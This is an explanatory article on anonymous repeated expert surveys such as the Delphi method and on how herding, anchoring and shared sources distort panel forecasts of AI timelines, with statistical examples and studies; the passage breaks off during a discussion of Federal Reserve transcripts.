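# Anonymous repeated surveys of experts, and their use for forecasting AI timelines

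## What an anonymous repeated survey is

An anonymous repeated survey of experts is a way to collect forecasts on questions that nobody can yet settle by calculation or experiment. An organiser puts the same questions to a group of knowledgeable people (the panel), keeps names off the answers, shows the panel a summary, invites everyone to revise, and asks again months or years later. The best-known form is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists and central banks use similar surveys to forecast inflation and interest rates. More recently, researchers have used such surveys for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated capability.

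Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has publicly announced that very powerful AI will exist by 2028, and a board member wants to know what 25 of the company's researchers think. A panel of that size is realistic. In early 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its Claude model Opus 4.6 could easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems.

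The board member could ask for a show of hands at the next staff meeting, with the chief executive in the room, on whether 2028 is about right. Suppose eighteen people raise their hands. Some of them would give 2028 a 70% chance, while others would give it 15% and took "about right" to mean "not crazy". A few waited to see what the head of research did.

A discussion can bring out people's reasons, but *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), an account of RAND's work on group judgement, lists three problems with face-to-face groups. The person who talks most sways the result, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the talk, which Dalkey called noise, serves the interests of the speakers or the group and doesn't help solve the problem. People also change their judgement to fit the group's.

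A single open poll, such as a shared spreadsheet with a column for names and a column for years, removes the discussion, but participants can still see each other's answers. Whoever fills in row nine has read rows one to eight and knows that the chief executive will read row nine. Since the poll runs only once, the board member also can't learn whether the person who wrote 2060 knows something or misread the question, or whether anyone changes their mind when the next model comes out.

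### Probability forecasts, median years and quantiles

Part of the trouble with the show of hands is the question. Someone who is unsure has no clear way to answer "Do you think 2028?" They can instead give a probability forecast, which assigns a probability to a definite event happening by a definite date.

One of the 25 is an invented researcher named Ines. She gives a 10% chance that the event will have happened by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 90% by the end of 2070. If F(t) is her probability that the event will have happened by the end of year t, her quantile at level p is the earliest year in which F(t) reaches p. Her 10% quantile is therefore 2028, her 50% quantile, also called her median year, is 2035, and her 90% quantile is 2070.

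By subtraction, Ines puts 40% on the seven years from 2029 to 2035, another 40% on the 35 years from 2036 to 2070, and 10% on "later or never". She therefore gives each year in the earlier period about five times as much probability, on average, as each year in the later one. Her median year marks the halfway point of her probability, not the year in which she expects the event. A mean year would be a worse summary, because "never" has no date to average.

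Ines can also say, quite honestly, that powerful AI could arrive by 2028 and that she does not expect it to. Public dates often blur the two statements. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives an example: some of Anthropic's statements about its published date suggested a probability above one half, others something nearer a quarter. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though every survey defines it a little differently.)

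Organisers also use quantiles to summarise a whole panel's answers, which is easy to confuse with using them to describe one expert's forecast. In a RAND study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) worked out each expert's own 50% year for reliable weather forecasts. The middle expert's was 1975. A quarter of the experts had a 50% year before 1972, and a quarter had one after 1988. The dates 1972 and 1988 show how much the experts disagreed with each other, not how unsure any single expert was.

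Both kinds of spread can be very wide. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked when AI could feasibly do all human tasks or occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests reporting that the median expert thought this 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 60%. A reader who saw only the 20% median would not know that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 1% or less.

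### Anchoring and herding

Anchoring and herding can each move Ines's answer away from 2035. Anchoring happens when a number she has seen influences the number she gives. Herding happens when she moves her stated forecast toward other people's, because they may know something she doesn't, because being wrong along with others is safer for her reputation, or because disagreeing is unpleasant.

Anchoring can affect even an estimate that nobody else will see. Suppose an expert reads a chief executive's forecast of 2028, then makes her own by starting from 2028 and adding years until the answer seems plausible. She stops at 2032 and believes it. She would be herding if she still believed 2035 but wrote 2030 because her manager collects the forms.

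People can also herd for a more respectable reason. Ines may reason that the chief executive has seen training results that she has not, and sincerely change her forecast to 2031. This may well be the right thing for her to do, but the board member loses information, because the board member already had the chief executive's opinion and Ines's answer now partly repeats it.

Two hypothetical cases show the difference between herding and anchoring. If the number a respondent sees came from a roulette wheel, there is no person to agree with, so the respondent can't herd but may still anchor on the number. If nobody will read the answer, the respondent has no reputational reason to herd but may still anchor. When the number is a date given by a real leader, both effects are usually present, so a remedy for one can leave much of the problem in place.

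### Hidden names, rounds and waves

The method combines three features, and an organiser can use any of them without the others.

Hiding names makes people less likely to defer to others or hold back out of embarrassment. If nobody in the group knows that Ines answered 2035, she can disagree with the chief executive more easily. The organiser may still know who wrote what, because the rule Dalkey (1968) described in *Experiments in Group Prediction* is that the group never learns which member gave which opinion. Keeping a private list of names also lets the organiser match each person's later answers to their earlier ones. Anonymity doesn't remove the influence of a number that Ines has already read in the newspaper.

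A round is one set of estimates within a survey. In the first round, each person gives a private estimate before seeing anyone else's. The organiser then circulates a summary, typically the median, the spread and some reasons, and the panel answers again. This lets experts share their arguments, which they can't do in a simple poll, without the distractions of a meeting. For example, someone who has overlooked an obstacle can learn of it from a colleague's anonymous comment.

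In Dalkey's scheme the final answer is also a statistic, usually the median, rather than a statement everyone must sign. This reduces the pressure to agree, because an answer far from the rest in the last round still counts. The median is also at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers are, because if the truth is above the median, every answer at or below the median is at least as far off, and the same holds in reverse. This is a weak guarantee, and Dalkey cautioned that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one member, as well as at least as much information.

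A wave is one repetition of the whole survey, months or years after the last, when new evidence has come in. Repeating the survey keeps the answers up to date and lets the organiser see who changed their mind, and after what evidence. It also slowly builds a record of how accurate the forecasts were, as the earlier forecast dates pass.

In both rounds and waves, the same people answer the same questions again. If a second round follows quickly, the main new information the panel has seen is its own earlier answers, so a shift mostly reflects that feedback. Between waves, more has happened in the world, so a shift can also reflect those events.

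In June 1963 and again in January 1964, Gordon and Helmer asked a panel for the probability of another major war. The later answers were clearly lower, but it was difficult to tell whether this was due to the survey procedure or to events in the intervening seven months, which included the signing of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Gordon and Helmer suspected outside events, but the panel's membership had changed too much for the overall results to show the cause. They had to look at the few people who had answered both times, none of whom had raised their estimate for the next ten years.

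### Origins

Daye (2018), a historian of the method, dates its beginnings at RAND to 1948 and describes two decades of changing designs. A 1953 experiment introduced repeated questioning with controlled feedback. Its designers, Dalkey and Helmer, wrote it up a decade later in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Their stated aim was to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts, but a modern user may care just as much about the disagreement.

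The 1964 study made the method famous. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from population to weapons, each received four questionnaires about two months apart and made forecasts up to fifty years ahead. The automation panel was asked when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the study's description of the world in 2000 included such "high-IQ machines".

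In 1969 Dalkey roughly guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies had recently been finished, were under way or were being planned, with industry accounting for most of the growth. A backlash followed, some of it from RAND itself, which published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with rigorous questionnaires and experiments.

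In 1968 the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began a quarterly survey of professional economic forecasters. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs it and publishes individual forecasts under code numbers. Since 2012 the Federal Reserve has also charted its own policymakers' interest-rate projections as unnamed dots. Both have been repeated many times, but neither circulates participants' reasons between rounds, as Delphi does.

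Firschein (1973) reports an early Delphi study of AI researchers, who estimated when prototypes and commercial versions of hypothetical AI products would appear. The current run of surveys is much more recent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists earlier surveys from 2009 onward, including several from the 2010s. Their own Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs, had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, so its respondents change from wave to wave.

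The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is closer to a standing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

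### Why AI timelines are a hard case

A forecast of next quarter's inflation can be checked within months. Few long-range AI forecasts have come due, and one like ESPAI's, which gives a 50% chance by 2047, can't be checked for a long time unless the event comes early. Forecasters also revise their forecasts before the dates arrive. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, had AGI arriving in 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the forecasters behind the scenario judged progress to be running at about two thirds of the pace they had expected, and moved the likely arrival to between 2029 and 2032. Good forecasters should revise, but their earlier forecasts can be checked only if someone keeps a record of them.

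Experts may also disagree about what they are dating. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The 50% years were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though one would expect nearly the same date. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. If the board member's 25 researchers each mean something different by "very powerful AI", much of the spread in their answers may come from those definitions rather than from different expectations about the future.

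Insiders also have evidence that outsiders cannot see. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and 91% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults in a parallel survey, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Staff often get to try models before release, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out, so they may know more than the public.

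The Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* doubts that this explains the gap, noting that staff and public largely agreed about what AI can do today but disagreed about how fast it will improve. The argument has some force but is not conclusive, because someone who has watched a succession of unreleased models arrive has evidence about that speed. The 91% share could result from 1,334 people each weighing good private evidence or from all of them absorbing the same view from the company's leaders, and a single poll cannot distinguish between the two.

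Finally, a company's leaders have a stake in the answer. As TecnoAndroid points out, Anthropic sells AI in a market where a company's value depends heavily on what people expect AI to do next. The date a leader gives can also be a work plan. When OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki gave March 2028 for automated AI research, he called such dates internal goals around which the company organises itself, and Redwood Research could not tell how much of a prediction the date was. An OpenAI researcher who privately expects automated AI research in 2031 disagrees with both her employer's forecast and the schedule she is supposed to meet.

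## How herding makes many forecasts worth few

An employee who privately expects automated AI research in 2031 might write 2030 on a survey because her company is working toward 2028. One such adjustment barely changes a panel's average. But if all 25 panelists adjust their answers the same way, their errors are partly shared, and averaging doesn't remove the shared part.

### Why averaging needs independent errors

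Imagine n forecasters who are each wrong by some number of years, as often too early as too late. Each error has variance σ², so its standard deviation, σ, is roughly the typical size of an error. The correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The error of their average is the sum of the individual errors divided by n, so its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ²:

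variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and only σ²/n remains. With a σ of 10 years, averaging 25 forecasts gives a typical error of 2 years, and averaging 100 gives 1 year.

With a ρ of 0.3, σ²/n still shrinks as the panel grows, but the other term rises toward ρσ². The average of 25 forecasters now has a typical error of 5.7 years. With 100 forecasters the error falls to 5.5 years, and with ten thousand it is still about 5.5 years.

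The same formula gives an effective number of forecasters, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.3, 25 people are worth about three independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

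### The cost of following a leader

Copying a leader can produce such a correlation. Suppose the 25 researchers and their chief executive all have independent private errors of 10 years, so the chief executive knows no more than any one researcher. The researchers have all heard the chief executive's date, and each states a date that gives 60% weight to their own estimate and 40% to the chief executive's. Ines, who privately expects 2035 and has heard 2028, writes 2032.

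The error of the panel's average now has two parts. The private errors contribute 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 years, because averaging still reduces them. The leader's error contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4 years, because it is the same in every answer and averaging can't reduce it. The two parts are independent, so their squares add, and the total error is √(1.2² + 4²), or about 4.2 years.

| | Private estimates | 40% weight on the leader |
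|---|---|---|
| Spread of the 25 answers | 10 years | 6 years |
| Typical error of one forecaster | 10 years | 7.2 years |
| Typical error of the average | 2 years | 4.2 years |
| Error of the average that a reader would infer from the spread | 2 years | 1.2 years |

Herding makes the group look more certain while making it less accurate. A board member who sees a spread of 6 years and assumes the forecasts are independent will divide it by √25 and conclude that the average has an error of about 1.2 years. The real error is three and a half times as large.

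Each forecaster, meanwhile, has become more accurate. If Ines only wanted the best date for her own use, she should go further and put 50% weight on a leader who is as accurate as she is. That would cut her typical error to 7.1 years, but if everyone did the same, the panel's error would rise to 5.1 years, even if no one was timid or dishonest.

Following a leader helps the panel when the leader knows much more than its members. With a fixed 40% weight on the leader's forecast, the panel's average improves only if the leader's typical error is below 4 years, compared with 10 for a panel member. For 40% to be the best weight, the leader's error would have to be about 2.4 years. If the leader is only as accurate as a panel member, the best weight is 1/26, or about 4%, the same weight the leader would have as a twenty-sixth member.

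A chief executive who has seen unreleased training results might have that sort of advantage in forecasting next year's models. The advantage is less plausible for forecasts ten or twenty years out, where the results are less informative and the executive's commercial interest is just as strong.

### Why forecasters follow each other

In one economic model, perfectly rational people copy one another and so hide most of what they know. Banerjee published one version in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published another that year. In both, people choose one after another, and each person has a private hint and can see earlier choices but not the hints behind them.

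Suppose the question is whether AI will automate AI research by 2030. Beforehand, yes and no seem equally likely, and each researcher gets a hint that is right 70% of the time. The true answer is no. Asha gets a yes hint and says yes, and so does Ben. Carla gets a no hint, but she can work out that Asha and Ben both had yes hints, and two hints outweigh one, so she says yes. Dmitri knows that Carla would have said yes whatever her hint was, so he learns nothing from her answer. That leaves him in the same position as Carla, and he says yes too, as does everyone after him. Twenty-five people have agreed, but the board member has learned only Asha's and Ben's hints, which were both wrong.

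This is an information cascade. If people go with their own hint when their evidence is evenly balanced, the group in this example ends up in a wrong cascade about 16% of the time. A majority vote of 25 private answers would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

The cascade depends on coarse answers. If the researchers had stated probabilities, Asha would have said 70%, Ben 84% and Carla 70%, and Dmitri could have worked out Carla's hint from the drop. A shared spreadsheet with a yes/no column comes close to the model's conditions. Forecasters who write down full probability distributions are much less exposed to cascades, although they can still copy each other. A cascade also rests on very little evidence, so a modest piece of public news can reverse it, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch stressed.

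Scharfstein and Stein (1990) gave a different reason for copying, which is that managers want others to think them able. In their model, able managers tend to agree because they pick up the same truth, while less able ones pick up unrelated noise. A manager who contradicts a colleague therefore looks less able, and can protect her reputation by suppressing what she knows. Being wrong also damages her reputation less if others made the same mistake, since the same bad luck could have fooled able people. Economists have looked for this behaviour inside the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Colleagues may judge people who forecast AI timelines decades before the forecasts can be checked, so the temptation to copy could well be stronger than it is with interest rates.

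Concern for reputation can also drive forecasts apart. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analysed forecasting as a contest in which the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Someone who gives the same answer as everyone else must share the prize even when she is right, so she gains by exaggerating whatever makes her view different. A commentator who privately expects AGI in 2031 might publish 2029 if many others are saying 2032. Because exaggeration widens the spread of published forecasts and herding narrows it, that spread is a poor guide to how much experts disagree unless one knows what the forecasters were competing for.

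### Experiments on social influence

The leader example assumes that people give weight to others without regard to who is right. Real people might do better, for instance if those who know least change their answers most. Two much-cited experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether they do.

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and ran 12 sessions of 12 people. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated the answers to six factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. Between estimates, they saw no one else's answers for two questions, the group's average for two, and everyone's individual answers for two. The experimenters paid students for being close to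 the truth, but not for agreeing with each other, and deliberately left out leaders, persuasion and group pressure.

Even this mild influence made the estimates converge, without significantly reducing the error of the group's combined answer. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. A range around the middle answer had to include about one more person on each side to contain the true value than it did in the groups that saw nothing. Meanwhile, the students became more confident. A decision-maker consulting such a group would see confident people in close agreement, but would have less reason than before to trust that agreement.

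Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, used larger groups and varied whose answers each person could see. They placed 1,040 people in networks of 40, and another 320 answered alone. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats, then revised twice after seeing their neighbours' average answer. Everyone had four neighbours in half the networks, while the rest were stars, in which one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer.

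In the equal networks, the group average improved in 12 of 13 trials, and its error fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the initial answers. When people revised alone, their group's average did not change significantly. The networked groups improved because people who started further from the truth revised more, even after Becker and colleagues allowed for how far each person's answer was from their neighbours' answers. Accurate people revised less and so had more influence.

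In the star networks, whether the group average improved depended on the central person's answer. When that answer was on the same side of the group average as the truth, the average's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The central people had no title or special knowledge, and nobody knew they were central. Choosing a more accurate person for the centre would also have been difficult, because a person's accuracy on one question hardly predicted their accuracy on another. The correlation was about 0.04 for questions about quantities and 0.03 for percentages.

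Network shape partly explains why influence can help in one group and harm in another. Centola (2022), *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies centralisation, meaning how unequally connections are spread, as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Centralisation does not fully reconcile the two experiments, though, because the Zurich groups were also equal networks, in which everyone saw the same average or the same list of answers.

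Much of the remaining disagreement is probably statistical. Becker (2018), in a dissertation of the same title, used data from earlier experiments to argue that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement in the group's answer. Lorenz and colleagues found that the collective error declined slightly, especially when students saw the group's average, and their significance tests partly supported this.

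The two sets of results are also arithmetically consistent. For any set of answers, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of the group average plus the variance of the answers around that average. In the leader example, following the leader nearly halves the average individual squared error, from 100 (4 + 96) to 52 (17.4 + 34.6), but raises the group's squared error from 4 to 17.4. In Zurich the variance fell and the group's error stayed about the same, so the individuals must have become more accurate. Becker notes that a reanalysis by Farrell (2011) confirmed this.

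Becker's equal networks showed a version of the problem that worried Lorenz and colleagues. The spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55, while the error of the average fell only from 0.70 to 0.62. As a rough measure, the error went from about 0.7 times the spread to about 1.1 times. The groups became more accurate, but by less than the narrower spread suggested. The spread shrank by 43% in the equal networks and 42% in the stars, so a reader who saw only the final answers could not have told which groups had a dominant member.

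How far this carries over to AI timelines depends on whether the people who hold their ground are right. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a laboratory test of an anonymous Delphi-like procedure, group accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to be confidently wrong. When confident people are wrong, their stubbornness gives them extra influence on the group's answer. Nobody knows yet whether confident forecasters of AGI are right, because their forecasts can't yet be checked the way a guess about the candies in a jar can. Becker's dissertation also includes an experiment on financial forecasting, which is closer to forecasting AI timelines. Individuals became more accurate after seeing others' answers, but the group average did not noticeably improve, possibly because the effect was too small to detect.

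A dominant member can also help a group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Their model has the same form as the leader example, with a weight ω on one person's answer and 1 − ω on the group's average. They found that this centralised influence tended to help when the initial answers had a long tail of very high values, and to harm when the answers were more evenly spread. A few enormous guesses can badly distort an average, and a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them.

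Some experts answer with a year in the next century, which gives AI dates a long tail, but the median protects a survey from those answers without giving anyone extra influence. Chief executives are also not a random draw from the panel, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to found AI companies, and a leader's error may be in the same direction year after year.

### One report and a simultaneous revision

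Forecasters can also revise their forecasts in the same direction because they have all learned the same thing. An episode from November 2026 shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell this from herding.

On 5 November METR published an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. Anthropic was allowed to redact confidential material, and METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful.

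Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates. All of its forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They named the METR report as the biggest single reason for the change.

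The shift was large. In August the AI Futures Project had written that its timelines had barely changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then had the group's earliest forecast, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi reports.

Some facts about the AI 2027 forecasters could be read as signs of herding. They are colleagues who publish together, and one of them is better known than the others. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates in the original scenario started close to Kokotajlo's median, although the rest of the team also thought them among the most likely. The team has now converged on 2027. The wider community is also close-knit. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about AI catastrophe as a small world, and reports that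 METR acknowledges some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

But the team's members have not always agreed, and their forecasts have not always moved earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team in 2025, gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and put other members' medians later in the decade or in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Regular contact does not always produce agreement either. Redwood Research thanked both Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion on a post in which it gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance.

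How forecasts change is a better test for herding than whether they change. Suppose three forecasters had put 10%, 25% and 50% on a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and all three agree that METR's result is four times as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's odds by four, which gives 31%, 57% and 80%, so they still disagree widely. If all three came back with 60% instead, that would suggest they had moved toward each other, because the forecaster who started at 10% would have multiplied their odds by 13.5 and the one who started at 50% by only 1.5.

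The test isn't conclusive, because forecasters may honestly differ about how much a report tells them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he made only minor changes because he had already made the major ones, and argues that people who moved a lot were correcting earlier mistakes. If he is right, those with the latest dates should have moved furthest, and the group would have converged without any copying. The project's published statement also leaves some disagreement, giving a range of 35% to 65% for the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

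The most useful evidence would be private estimates that each forecaster revised after reading the report but before discussing it. If those estimates already pointed to 2027, the report moved the forecasters, but if they were scattered and converged only after a meeting, colleagues did. An organiser could also watch how forecasters react if METR lowers its estimate. Those who were responding to the report ought to move back, while those following a colleague will wait for the colleague to move.

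Informed forecasters outside the group read the same report and did not all arrive at the same date. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued in the opposite direction from the AI Futures Project, citing OpenAI and Google data showing that AI handled much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts had suggested. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, on a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. This disagreement counts somewhat against the idea that the report was overwhelming evidence, and leaves open whether the project's members were persuaded by the report or by each other.

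Even if every forecaster responded honestly and alone, all of them now depend on METR's estimate, so any mistake in it enters all their dates. This shared dependence raises ρ in the formula and affects the board member's error bars, as copying would. As with the leader in the earlier example, relying on METR improves the panel's average only if its estimate is accurate enough to justify the weight forecasters give it.

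Agreement between methods has the same problem. Lifland and colleagues ran several extrapolations and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One kept only the runs of their model that matched the acceleration they had derived from METR's report, and another extended a graph that Anthropic had published about its own automation. These extrapolations are useful checks on the reasoning but much weaker checks on the data, since several of them draw on what a single company measured or disclosed. OpenAI's figures describe a different company and can't confirm or refute METR's, but their errors are different, so they are valuable to someone who already has five forecasts based on METR.

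### Shared AI assistants

Panelists can also come to share a source without any public event. If many of them consult the same AI model before answering, the model's error enters their forecasts just as a leader's would, even if nobody defers to the model or knows that colleagues are using it.

Forecasting tools built on such models are now good enough that people may be tempted to use them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, behind two humans. These tools usually add a research procedure to a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude. In the post, two of them gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8% that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The similar answers might be a sign of shared errors, but they might equally mean that the evidence points to a number in that range,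 since a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. One question is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

If every member of the 25-person panel puts 40% weight on one assistant with a typical error of 10 years, the average is off by 4.2 years, the same as with the chief executive. If half of them use a different assistant whose errors are independent of the first one's, the error falls to about 3.1 years. In practice, the benefit of mixing assistants is likely to be smaller, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. That text includes the dates that AI leaders have announced, so an expert who avoids the news but asks an assistant may still be influenced by those dates.

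Good performance in tournaments is a reason to give an assistant some weight, but mostly on questions like the ones in those tournaments, which resolve within months. Assistants have no comparable record on dates in the 2030s. An organiser can ask each member for a private estimate before they open an assistant, and record which assistant they then use. Giving an assistant to a randomly chosen half of the panel would show whether it narrows the spread of answers. To learn whether it also leads members to make the same errors, the organiser would need to include questions that resolve soon, because only those reveal the errors.

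## What hiding names changes

An organiser who promises anonymity has to say from whom. Ines might want to keep her forecast from four audiences. Her fellow panellists might think less of her for an odd answer, or defer to her if she is senior. Her employer might consider her forecast when deciding whether to promote her. Journalists and investors might use her forecast of 2035 to challenge the chief executive's forecast of 2028. She usually has the least reason to worry about the organiser, unless the organiser works for the same company, in which case telling the organiser may amount to telling her employer.

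Hiding experts' names from one audience often doesn't hide them from another. The organiser of a Delphi survey may still know who gave each answer. In a closed committee meeting, members are shielded from the public but not from their colleagues. A survey run by a company's personnel department may keep an employee's name from the newspapers but not from the people who set her pay.

Many AI company staff choose anonymity when it is offered. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of its 1,134 entries, 267 (24%) were from people who had withheld their names. Signing hardly meant defying their employers, since Anthropic's chief executive also signed and both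 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some of the 267 may have signed before they knew that, and others may have been thinking of the press or a future employer.

The letter is not evidence of what its signatories forecast, since someone could sign it whether they expected automated AI research in 2028 or in 2045. The signatories were also self-selected. They make up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a rough count that thezvi reproduces, which is based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Nobody knows how many of the 267 anonymous signatories would have signed openly if that had been the only option.

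### Following one person by code

With a persistent random code, an organiser can match Ines's answers from wave to wave without knowing who she is. For the board member's panel of 25, it could work as follows:

1. Someone outside the company, such as a university survey office, lists the 25 names and draws a random number for each. This list is the key. Ines gets 4817.
2. The key holder sends each person a private link that contains their code.
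3. Ines's answers go straight to an analyst, who sees that 4817 gave a median year of 2035 but has no list of names.
4. Ines uses the same code in the next wave. If 4817 now answers 2032, the analyst knows that one person has moved three years earlier.
5. The analyst tells the key holder which codes have not answered, and the key holder sends the reminders.

The key holder has the list of names and codes, and the analyst has the coded answers, so they would have to combine their files to identify Ines. The key holder should therefore be someone the chief executive can't order to hand over the list. The codes also have to be random. If the organiser makes them from staff numbers, or by running email addresses through a standard formula, anyone with a staff directory may be able to rebuild the key.

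The Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quarterly US survey of economists, has a simpler system. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each panellist has a confidential number, which stays the same for every variable they forecast. The bank lists recent contributors separately, so outsiders can learn who took part and can follow a numbered forecaster for years, but they can't match names to numbers. The bank's staff can, so panellists have to trust them.

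Someone also has to maintain the key that matches ID numbers to forecasters. The Philadelphia Fed's *Caveats on Using the Individual Identification Numbers* describes forecasters in the early data who disappear for a long time and then return. The staff suspect that the survey's previous organisers gave the same number to two different people, but they can't check because they have no paper records from those years. They also have to decide whether a forecaster who changes jobs keeps the same number. The number stays with the firm if the forecast seems to belong mainly to the firm, and otherwise it moves with the person. On an AI panel, the number should move with the person, because the organiser wants to know how each expert's views change. The organiser should also record the date of the move, since the expert may have lost access to one company's unreleased models and gained access to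 another's.

If each expert keeps the same code in every wave, anyone who identifies an expert's answer in one wave can read all of that expert's other answers, past and future.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

In 1993 the US central bank accidentally tested what happens when people lose their anonymity. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. The members believed, correctly, that staff then erased the tapes, but staff had first typed up nearly everything and kept a copy.

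Most members learned of this archive in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members assumed future ones would be published too. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication might leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said when they knew it wasn't. Greenspan and the other members heard the discussion in both periods, so only the public audience changed.

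Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this change to study open disagreement. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the other members then gave their views. Meade and Stasavage coded their statements from 1989 to 1997 and found that members were less likely to disagree aloud after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Publishing the transcripts made no difference to the votes, as expected, because the Fed had published those all along. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

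The committee might still have had less to argue about in the mid-1990s for reasons these controls missed. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, addressed this by comparing newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have less established reputations, so publicity should affect them more, whereas a quiet economy affects everyone. The researchers used software to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006 into topics.

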